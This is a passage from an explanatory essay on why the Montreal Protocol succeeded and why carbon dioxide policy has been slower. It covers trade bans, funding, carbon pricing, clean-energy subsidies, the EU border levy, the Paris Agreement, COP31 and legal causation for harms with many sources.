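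Halving emissions would not have stopped CFCs from building up. In the late 1980s, the atmosphere held roughly 10 million tonnes of CFC-12. About 1% of this broke down each year, while people emitted about 400,000 tonnes, so the total grew by about 300,000 tonnes a year. If emissions had fallen by half, it would still have grown by about 100,000 tonnes a year. It would have started to shrink only once emissions had fallen by more than about three quarters.

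The negotiators had allowed for such a mistake. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, and members can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical. If they cannot agree unanimously, a qualified majority is enough, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

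| Meeting | Deadline for CFCs in developed countries | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half from 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 | Fund for poorer countries; two solvents added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 | HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide added |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already passed | Cuts in HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate |

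Developing countries got later deadlines and had until 2010 to stop making CFCs. The gradual tightening made it easier to join in 1987, because a government that doubted the science only had to accept a modest first step. By the time the members voted to go further, the evidence was stronger and companies were developing substitutes.

### Why staying out stopped paying

A country that kept making CFCs could have benefited from the ozone layer's recovery while its factories took business from countries that stopped. To prevent this, the treaty bans members from trading CFCs with non-members. It also bans members from importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member is exempt if it can show that it meets the treaty's limits.

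Scott Barrett explained the effect of this ban in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country $10 million and saves every country, including itself, $0.3 million in damage. Under a trade ban, each country also loses $0.3 million for every country it can no longer trade with. The table shows the result for one country, in millions of dollars.

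| Other countries that have joined | No ban: it joins | No ban: it stays out | Ban: it joins | Ban: it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.7 | 0 | −39.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 15.0 | −9.4 | 0 |
| 66 | 10.1 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 99 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 20.0 | 0 |

Without the ban, the problem is a prisoners' dilemma, because a country is always 9.7 million better off staying out, even though every country would gain 20 million if all joined. The ban turns it into a coordination game, in which a country does better to join if at least 66 others have done so, because most of its trading partners are then members.

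The first country to join would still lose 39.4 million, so the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. In the example, the treaty could require 67 ratifications before taking effect. A country that ratified early would then lose nothing if the others held back, and would gain if they joined. Refunds to pass-holders in Ithaca would have worked the same way.

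A threat to cut off trade works only if other countries believe it, since cutting off trade also hurts the countries that do it. In the example, a member loses 9.9 million when 33 countries are outside the treaty, but only 0.3 million when one country is outside. Barrett adds that members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise CFC production could have moved to non-members and undone their cuts.

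The ban's effect is hard to measure, because if the threat of it persuades every country to join, it is never used. Some evidence suggests that it mattered. South Korea, which exported electronics and cars with air conditioning, had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join, since most countries do not recognize it as a state, but it followed the rules to protect its exports.

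### Paying poorer countries to join

China and India had less to fear from the ban because of their large home markets, and they stayed out at first. They used few CFCs, but hundreds of millions of people there were hoping to buy their first refrigerator. The treaty let developing countries consume up to 0.3 kilograms per person a year during their ten-year grace period. If China and India had both reached that limit, they would have used about 560,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986.

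China and India argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In London in 1990, the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in meeting their obligations, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The fund started with 160 million dollars for three years, with another 80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their timing suggests that money mattered more to them than the threat to their trade.

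The fund received a record 965 million dollars for 2024–2026. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on 695 million for the next three years, of which only 360 million is new and the rest is unspent money. *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (KT Press, 2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at 1.23 to 1.69 billion. The group favours faster cuts, so its estimate may be high, but it had recommended only about the same amount as last time, and governments agreed on 28% less.

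### Ozone, skin cancer and warming

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs released decades ago are still in the air. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that its 2022 assessment with the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now projects that Antarctic ozone will reach that level in the 2070s. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

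The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. In 2025, the ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the average peak for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026, an unusually strong ring of polar winds trapped cold air over the continent, and the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, covering 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, told ABC Audio that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000 (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

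Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year. In their simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that by 2030 the treaty will prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that it will prevent 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths in total among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. All of these figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the treaty. They probably overstate its effect, since some countries would surely have cut CFCs on their own as the damage became obvious.

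CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The original measures may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin of IISD, a Canadian think tank. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment, which requires cuts in HFCs, should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), though most of the cuts are still to come.

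An exemption in the original treaty is now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. *Repair delayed* (2026), Down To Earth's account of the study, reports a leakage rate of about 3.6% and a 163% increase in use between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply about 19 times as much leakage as there would be at the assumed rate and the 2000 level of use.

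At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery outside the polar regions from about 2066 to 2073. WMO's recovery date is 2040, so the study evidently uses a different measure of recovery, probably the amount of chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere. The treaty's members could require factories to leak less or could end the exemption.

### The rogue emissions of CFC-11

The trade ban discourages countries from staying outside the treaty, but it does not stop companies in member countries from cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11, formerly common in insulating foam, was disappearing from the air only about half as fast as before. Its production should have ended worldwide by 2010, but they calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings still leak CFC-11,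 but these leaks could not easily explain the increase. The amount of the gas in the northern hemisphere was also growing relative to the southern, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) located the emissions more precisely. When stations in South Korea and Japan measured sudden rises in CFC-11, they used weather models to trace where the air had come from. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

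The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 world emissions had fallen to about their earlier level, and scientists expected only a short delay to the ozone layer's recovery. In this case the treaty worked without a formal penalty on China. Public evidence tracing the emissions to particular provinces was enough to prompt action, at least from a government that had little to gain from the illegal trade.

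But eastern China accounted for only about half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few stations can detect emissions from large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, members discussed new stations in the regions with the poorest coverage but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas whose concentration in the air implies much higher emissions than countries report. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, which is a weak response if some of the reports are false.

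### Was this an easy case?

Sceptics say the treaty succeeded mainly because the problem was easy. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), stresses how much the United States stood to gain. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided over more than a century. Even if no other country acted, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on the value placed on lives saved far in the future, but if the EPA had exaggerated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have been worth more than six times its cost. Because the United States stood to gain even by acting alone, it did not face a prisoners' dilemma.

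There were also few producers to regulate. One American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Large chemical companies could hope to profit from a ban, because they could develop and sell substitutes more easily than small rivals. And consumers hardly had to change their habits, because a refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold.

Many of the cheap substitutes for CFCs did not exist when governments signed the treaty. DuPont had cut back its research on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would pay more for a substitute. In 1986 it said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty's expert panels then sped up the search, because engineers from competing companies met there to work out which uses of CFCs they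 could replace. Electronics manufacturers found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solvents, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

This reply is convincing about the price of the substitutes, although no treaty could have created substitutes if the chemistry had been much harder. The sceptics are right that self-interest explains why the United States led, but it explains much less about why the rest of the world followed. Ozone loss is small in the tropics, and people with darker skin have a lower risk of skin cancer, so many poorer countries had little to gain from their own cuts. It is hard to see why they would have paid for the cuts without the fund and the trade ban.

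The trade ban itself would be harder to copy. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but not whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board. The treaty allowed for a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 the members decided such a ban was not feasible. Carbon dioxide raises the same difficulty for most goods, since it is emitted during production and leaves no trace in the finished product. The European Union's border levy therefore has to rely on records of how much each producer emitted.

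## Carbon dioxide: why policy has been slow and what has worked

Governments could end CFC production by regulating a few chemical companies. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, boilers, steelworks and burning forests in every country, and for a long time nobody had a cheap substitute for the fuels that produce most of it. The world will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific count reported in The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

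### Why each tonne adds about the same warming

The warming from carbon dioxide is almost proportional to the total amount people have emitted since the industrial revolution. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that counts emissions each year, estimated that from January 2026 the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes before reaching 1.5°C of warming, 525 billion before 1.7°C and 1,055 billion before 2°C. Each extra tenth of a degree therefore takes about 177 billion tonnes, both between 1.5 and 1.7°C and between 1.7 and 2°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) rounds this to 200 billion, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. At UNEP's ratio, one tonne warms the planet by about half a trillionth of a degree.

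This near-proportion results from two effects that happen to cancel out. Carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the heat radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so each further tonne in the air traps a little less heat. But as the oceans grow warmer and more acidic, they take up a smaller share of emissions, so more of each further tonne stays in the air. Two effects also offset each other after emissions stop. The oceans keep removing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but they also absorb less and less heat from the air, so temperatures stay roughly level.

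Halving emissions would therefore only halve the speed of warming. The world now warms by a tenth of a degree about every five years, and at half the emissions that would take about ten. Warming stops only when people emit no more carbon dioxide than they remove. By comparison, cutting CFC-12 emissions by about three quarters was enough to make the amount in the air fall.

Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2014 that a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly its full effect on temperature within about ten years. The warming then lasts for centuries, so most of the people it harms will live decades after the emission, many of them in countries that emitted little.

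### Deaths per tonne

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many people die because of one additional tonne. For each year from 2020 to 2100, he multiplied the extra warming from a tonne emitted in 2020 by the number of extra deaths that another degree would cause in that year. He then added up the years:

deaths per tonne = sum over all years of (extra warming × extra deaths per degree).

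Bressler estimated warming with a standard economic model of the climate. To estimate deaths, he surveyed 100 studies and chose those that came closest to a full global estimate and allowed for adaptation, such as air conditioning. The result covers only deaths related to temperature, so it excludes deaths from floods, hunger, war and infectious disease.

In a scenario with 4.1°C of warming by 2100, each additional million tonnes causes 226 deaths, or one for every 4,434 tonnes, which is what 3.5 average Americans or 146 average Nigerians emit in their lifetimes. On this estimate, 440,000 car trips that emit 10 kilograms each would cause one death. Most of the deaths come late in the century, with five between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100, because each degree of warming kills more people than the one before. The same million tonnes would cause 107 deaths if the world limited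 warming to 2.4°C, so the harm from a tonne emitted today depends partly on what other people emit later.

Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, made a much rougher estimate that includes hunger, disease, violence and migration. He supposed that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon, enough for about 2°C of warming, would cause about a billion early deaths over one to two centuries. That is about one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

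| Estimate | Deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 4.1°C by 2100 | 226 | −171 to 678 |
| Bressler, 2.4°C by 2100 | 107 | −216 to 522 |
| Parncutt, all causes | 273 | 82 to 818 |

The first and last estimates are close only by coincidence, since they count different deaths over different periods. The negative numbers mean that warming might prevent more deaths from cold than it causes from heat.

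Bressler's central figure of 226 deaths per million tonnes may be too high for the deaths it covers. In his high-warming scenario, yearly deaths rise from about 100,000 at 2°C, around 2050, to 4.6 million at about 4°C, around 2100, an average of roughly 2.2 million more deaths a year for each degree. By UNEP's ratio, a million tonnes adds half a millionth of a degree, which would cause about 1.1 deaths a year, or 55 in half a century. To reach 226, each tonne would have to cause about four times as much warming as it does under UNEP's ratio.

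Later estimates also vary widely. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) used death records from 40 countries to estimate the damage from changes in mortality. Their figure was 37 dollars a tonne under high emissions, with half of their results between −8 and 73 dollars. They projected the most harm in hot, poor places and gains in some cold ones. The estimate also depends heavily on how researchers value lives. Bressler notes that in an earlier version of the study, the figure rose from 38 to 149 dollars when the calculation valued all lives equally instead of valuing lives in richer regions more highly.

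### Tipping points and the worst cases

All these estimates assume that damage grows smoothly with temperature. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on such thresholds in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*.

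| System | Warming at which it may tip (range) | Likely duration of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which warms northern Europe | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years |

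NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the world has warmed by about 1.4°C, which is within the range for several of these systems. Tipping points also make it riskier to exceed a temperature limit, even if temperatures later fall back below it. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt may survive a few hot decades, but a coral reef may not, and cooling the planet afterwards would not bring back extinct species.

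Tipping points raise economists' estimates of the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide. Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021) estimated an increase of about 25%, with a one in ten chance that the damage more than doubles. The 25% figure is probably too low, because they could include only effects that researchers had already modelled. Uncertainty about tipping points may also weaken cooperation, since the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed to cooperate when they did not know where the threshold was.

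Researchers disagree about whether climate change could be an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord put the chance at about one in 1,000 over the next century. John Halstead, in a 2022 report on climate change and the long-term future, put the indirect risk at around one in 100,000. Both doubt that heat alone would kill everyone. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would make some regions too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, and that 11 or 12°C would spread these conditions to most places where people now live. Present policies lead to much less warming than that by 2100.

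Luke Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that this focus on direct effects misses the greater danger. Failed harvests, migration and war could reinforce one another, and a society already in crisis might not survive another shock. They also point out that researchers have studied warming above 3°C too little for anyone to be confident about its effects. Halstead replies that most societies will probably be richer and better able to adapt, and that it is hard to explain convincingly how even severe damage could lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

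Halstead is more convincing about extinction at the temperatures now projected. But nobody can calculate how much climate change adds to other risks such as nuclear war, so an estimate of one in 100,000 is more precise than the evidence allows. This dispute matters little for policy, because ordinary estimates of the damage already justify much larger cuts than governments are making.

### Free riding or domestic conflict?

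The usual explanation for slow policy is free riding among states. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. A country that suffers 1% of the damage gains $1.90 by emitting one tonne less, and a country that suffers 15% gains less than $29. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore refuse to pay for most of the cuts that would benefit the world.

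Governments have sometimes made this calculation openly. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the official estimate to about a seventh of its previous level. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that required cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones. Voters also care what other countries do. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary treaties, and found more support for those with more participating countries.

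Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries, between people who would gain from it and people who would lose. Coal companies and their workers know what they stand to lose, while the benefits of a stable climate are spread over everyone. On their account, and contrary to the usual explanation, a country can fail to act even if its leaders don't care what other governments do.

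Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, summarize the argument that free riding should have two visible effects. Governments should respond to one another's policies, and they should do nothing without a treaty that limits free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger find little sign of either. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, before the first UN climate treaty existed. The European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol even after President Bush rejected it in 2001.

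More recent events fit this pattern. No other country left the Paris Agreement when President Trump announced the first US withdrawal in 2017. Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming* (2025) reports that UNEP expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the effect of US policy reversals in the following years.

But free riding doesn't imply either of the two effects. In a prisoners' dilemma, a country has no reason to change its policy when another one leaves a treaty, because its best choice stays the same. Even a selfish government would make some cuts. With the figures above, a country that suffers 15% of the damage should make every cut that costs less than 29 dollars a tonne. The theory predicts that countries will do too little, and they have done too little.

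Sweden's carbon tax is harder to explain. The country produces less than 1% of world output, so its own share of the damage is probably below 2 dollars a tonne, yet the tax is more than 100 dollars a tonne. Swedish politicians and voters evidently had other motives, such as raising revenue or doing what they thought was right. The tax has long spared much of heavy industry. Both theories can explain this, since the exempt firms faced foreign competitors and lobbied hard.

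Domestic conflict explains sudden changes of policy much better. Australia began charging for carbon in 2012 and stopped in 2014, after a party that had campaigned against the charge won an election. Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge in 2025, even though most households got back more in rebates than they paid directly. The United States passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and withdrew many of them in 2025. In those years, power changed hands or politicians feared that it would, while the costs of climate change did not suddenly rise or fall.

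The two problems also make each other worse. According to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, fossil fuel producers either pass the costs of climate policy on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. Lobbyists can argue against cuts at home by pointing to other countries' emissions. Robert Byrd, who co-sponsored the Senate resolution of 1997, represented West Virginia, a coal state. His vote is poor evidence that free riding was the real obstacle, because he had good reason to oppose a treaty even if every country had joined.

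If free riding is the main obstacle, countries need a treaty that penalizes them for staying out. If the main obstacle is domestic politics, governments have to compensate some of those who lose from cutting emissions, outvote them, or build up industries that gain from the cuts.

### What carbon prices and standards have achieved

A carbon price makes emitters pay for some of the damage they do to others. Governments either tax each tonne or set up a cap-and-trade scheme. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 schemes in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing*. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by 5 to 21% compared with what would have happened without them. Studies that find a large effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4 to 15%.

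This is good evidence that even low carbon prices reduce emissions, but the total effect is small. The World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and trading schemes in 2025, covering about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If each scheme reduced the emissions it covers by 10%, world emissions would be about 3% lower. Most schemes charge far less than 190 dollars a tonne. Higher prices would reduce emissions more, but voters can see exactly what a carbon price costs them.

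The cost of emissions standards is less visible. A government can, for example, require new cars to emit less on average and leave manufacturers to work out how. Average emissions of new cars in the European Union had been rising for three years when a stricter limit took effect in 2020, and that year they fell by 12%. Subsidies for electric cars, which several governments raised at the same time, contributed to the fall. But such standards don't reduce emissions from cars already on the road, and someone whose car uses less fuel may drive it more.

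*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Annika Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) looked for sudden large falls in emissions in 41 countries and checked which policies had come into force shortly before. Among about 1,500 policies, it found 63 successes, most of them combinations of measures. Subsidies and bans worked much better alongside a carbon price than alone. Britain, for example, combined a minimum carbon price with pollution limits, support for wind power and a deadline for closing coal plants. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after September 2024. The method misses policies that work gradually, so it probably undervalues long-term investment in new technology.

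### Subsidies that made clean energy cheap

In 2000 Germany promised anyone who installed solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. The policy cost several hundred euros for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided at the time, which was very poor value judged by those emissions alone. But the guaranteed demand encouraged companies to improve the panels and build larger factories, first in Germany and Japan and then mainly in China.

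The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total amount ever installed has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or a roughly 1,000-fold increase, reduce the price to about 11% of its original level. Since 2010, electricity from large solar plants has become about 90% cheaper, and lithium-ion battery packs more than 90% cheaper. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in panel prices between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. That share is uncertain because larger markets also encourage private research, but few panels would have sold in those years without government support.

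German electricity customers paid for much of the subsidy that made solar panels cheaper worldwide. Cheap solar power is a public good, so countries had an incentive to free ride on each other's spending. A few governments subsidized it anyway, partly because they hoped to build an export industry. As prices fell, other countries could install solar panels because they cost less than a new coal plant, without having to trust others to cut their emissions. The subsidies also gave firms, workers and homeowners a reason to defend climate policy.

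The Straits Times reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Emissions from coal are still set to rise by 0.6% in 2026. Cheap solar panels alone are not enough to close coal plants that are already paid for, and steel, cement and aviation still lack substitutes as cheap as the fuels they use.

### Climate clubs and the European border levy

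In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a more direct remedy for free riding. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all goods from countries outside the club. In his model, which divided the world into 15 regions, no club with more than minimal emissions cuts held together without tariffs. With a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3% was enough to bring in most regions.

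Suppose a country emits 200 million tonnes a year and exports goods worth 100 billion dollars to club members. A 3% tariff costs it at most 3 billion dollars a year. If it joins at a carbon price of 25 dollars, it might cut 30 million tonnes at an average cost of 12.50 dollars, or 375 million dollars in total, so it gains by joining. At a price of 100 dollars, it might cut 120 million tonnes at an average cost of 50 dollars, or 6 billion dollars in total, so paying the tariff would be cheaper. A higher carbon price therefore needs a much higher tariff to make joining worthwhile.

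As with the Montreal trade ban, joining the club pays only once enough trading partners have joined. If the same country sold members only 10 billion dollars' worth of goods, the tariff would cost it 300 million dollars, less than even the cheaper cuts. A tariff on all goods would also break World Trade Organization rules, and countries outside the club could retaliate with tariffs of their own.

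The European Union's border levy is much narrower. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide that producers emitted in making them. The charge follows the price of European emission permits, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Its main purpose is to stop factories from moving abroad to avoid the European price. The EU used to prevent this by giving its own producers free permits, which it is withdrawing gradually, and it reduces the import charge while they remain. If a foreign producer's emissions match the EU's benchmark, the importer owes the charge on only 2.5% of them in 2026, and on all of them from 2034.

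The deduction gives other governments a reason to charge for carbon, since they can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. But the incentive is weak for a country that exports few of the listed goods to Europe. Exporters can also reduce the charge by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Nobody can yet measure the effect on emissions, and importers cannot buy the certificates for their 2026 purchases until February 2027.

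The levy also causes resentment. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) reports that India calls it a non-tariff barrier. Indian producers pay for a European policy that their government did not agree to. Poorer countries with small historical emissions have the strongest case for an exemption or a share of the revenue.

### The Paris Agreement in late 2026

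Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Experts review what governments report, but a country that misses its target faces no penalty. These terms made it easy for nearly every government to join, but left the incentive to free ride as strong as before. Supporters hope that publicity, pressure at home and other countries' example will take the place of penalties. Courts have also begun to say what else international law requires.

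UNEP says the Paris Agreement has played a key role in lowering projected warming and spreading renewable energy (Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025), though as a UN agency it is not a neutral judge of UN agreements. At the time of the Paris conference, common projections of warming by 2100 under existing policies were around 3.5°C or more, and the same kind of projection is now 2.8°C. But cheaper solar panels and batteries would have lowered it even without a treaty.

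UNEP's 2026 report, as Mail & Guardian describes it, gives a less hopeful picture of the pledges.

| If governments | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue present policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges, then make similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

UNEP still considers it possible to limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100, but even on its best path, warming would first reach 1.7 or 1.8°C around mid-century. That path requires emissions to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, while countries' pledges add up to a cut of 5 to 8%. Bringing the temperature back down would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently, which may not be feasible. Even then, the chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would be about 50%.

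A year earlier, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C based on the pledges. The outlook has worsened because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions upwards and the United States left the agreement for the second time, in January 2026. Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention of 1992. NDTV reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and power companies burned more coal.

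World greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting other gases by their warming effect. This was 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but the total could be wrong by 5.5 billion either way, so it does not show whether emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026).

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are expected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, only the third drop this century. In Boston 25 News' *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (2026), Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO attributes the drop mostly to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive. If clean energy were the cause, he argues, oil emissions would have levelled off before falling, but they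 were rising and then suddenly dropped by 2%. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute in Germany is more hopeful, because the switch to electric vehicles, especially in Asia, looks permanent. The two earlier drops, in 2009 and 2020, also came from crises, and emissions soon rose again. Total carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about 1% in 2026, because the increase from peat fires and deforestation was larger than the fall from fossil fuels.

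The 2026 UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without a general agreement. The final draft accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, although countries had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, however, sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. The presidency had an interest in showing that its compromise had nearly worked.

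Countries did agree on 36 other items, including guidance on carbon markets and a programme of talks on money for poorer countries. They adopted no decision on the programme for cutting emissions, because Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to a Delhi think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The conflict between winners and losers that Aklin and Mildenberger describe, here between states, explains such objections better than free riding does. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but a country that depends on selling oil and gas loses customers when they do. The conference's rules give the losers great power because governments have never agreed on a way to take such decisions by majority vote, which the members of the Montreal Protocol can use to tighten its limits.

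## The World Court's 2025 climate opinion: who answers for a harm with many sources

When governments cannot agree on climate policy, people harmed by climate change may turn to the courts. To win compensation, they normally have to show that the defendant caused their loss, and the usual test is whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's act. If a rising sea floods a village, each emitter can truthfully reply that the village would have flooded without its emissions, so nobody pays, which is a legal form of the inefficacy problem.

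In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty inside governments, which he called the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they had contributed and what they could have known. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top, who may have known little about the decision, and blaming everyone equally.

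Lawyers have long known that the usual test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the act, fails when there are more causes than the harm required. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) describes an alternative, the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of acts. Suppose five people push a car over a cliff when three would have been enough. The car would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, so under the usual test none of them caused it. But each belongs to a group of three that could not have moved the car with one person fewer, so the NESS test counts all five as causes.

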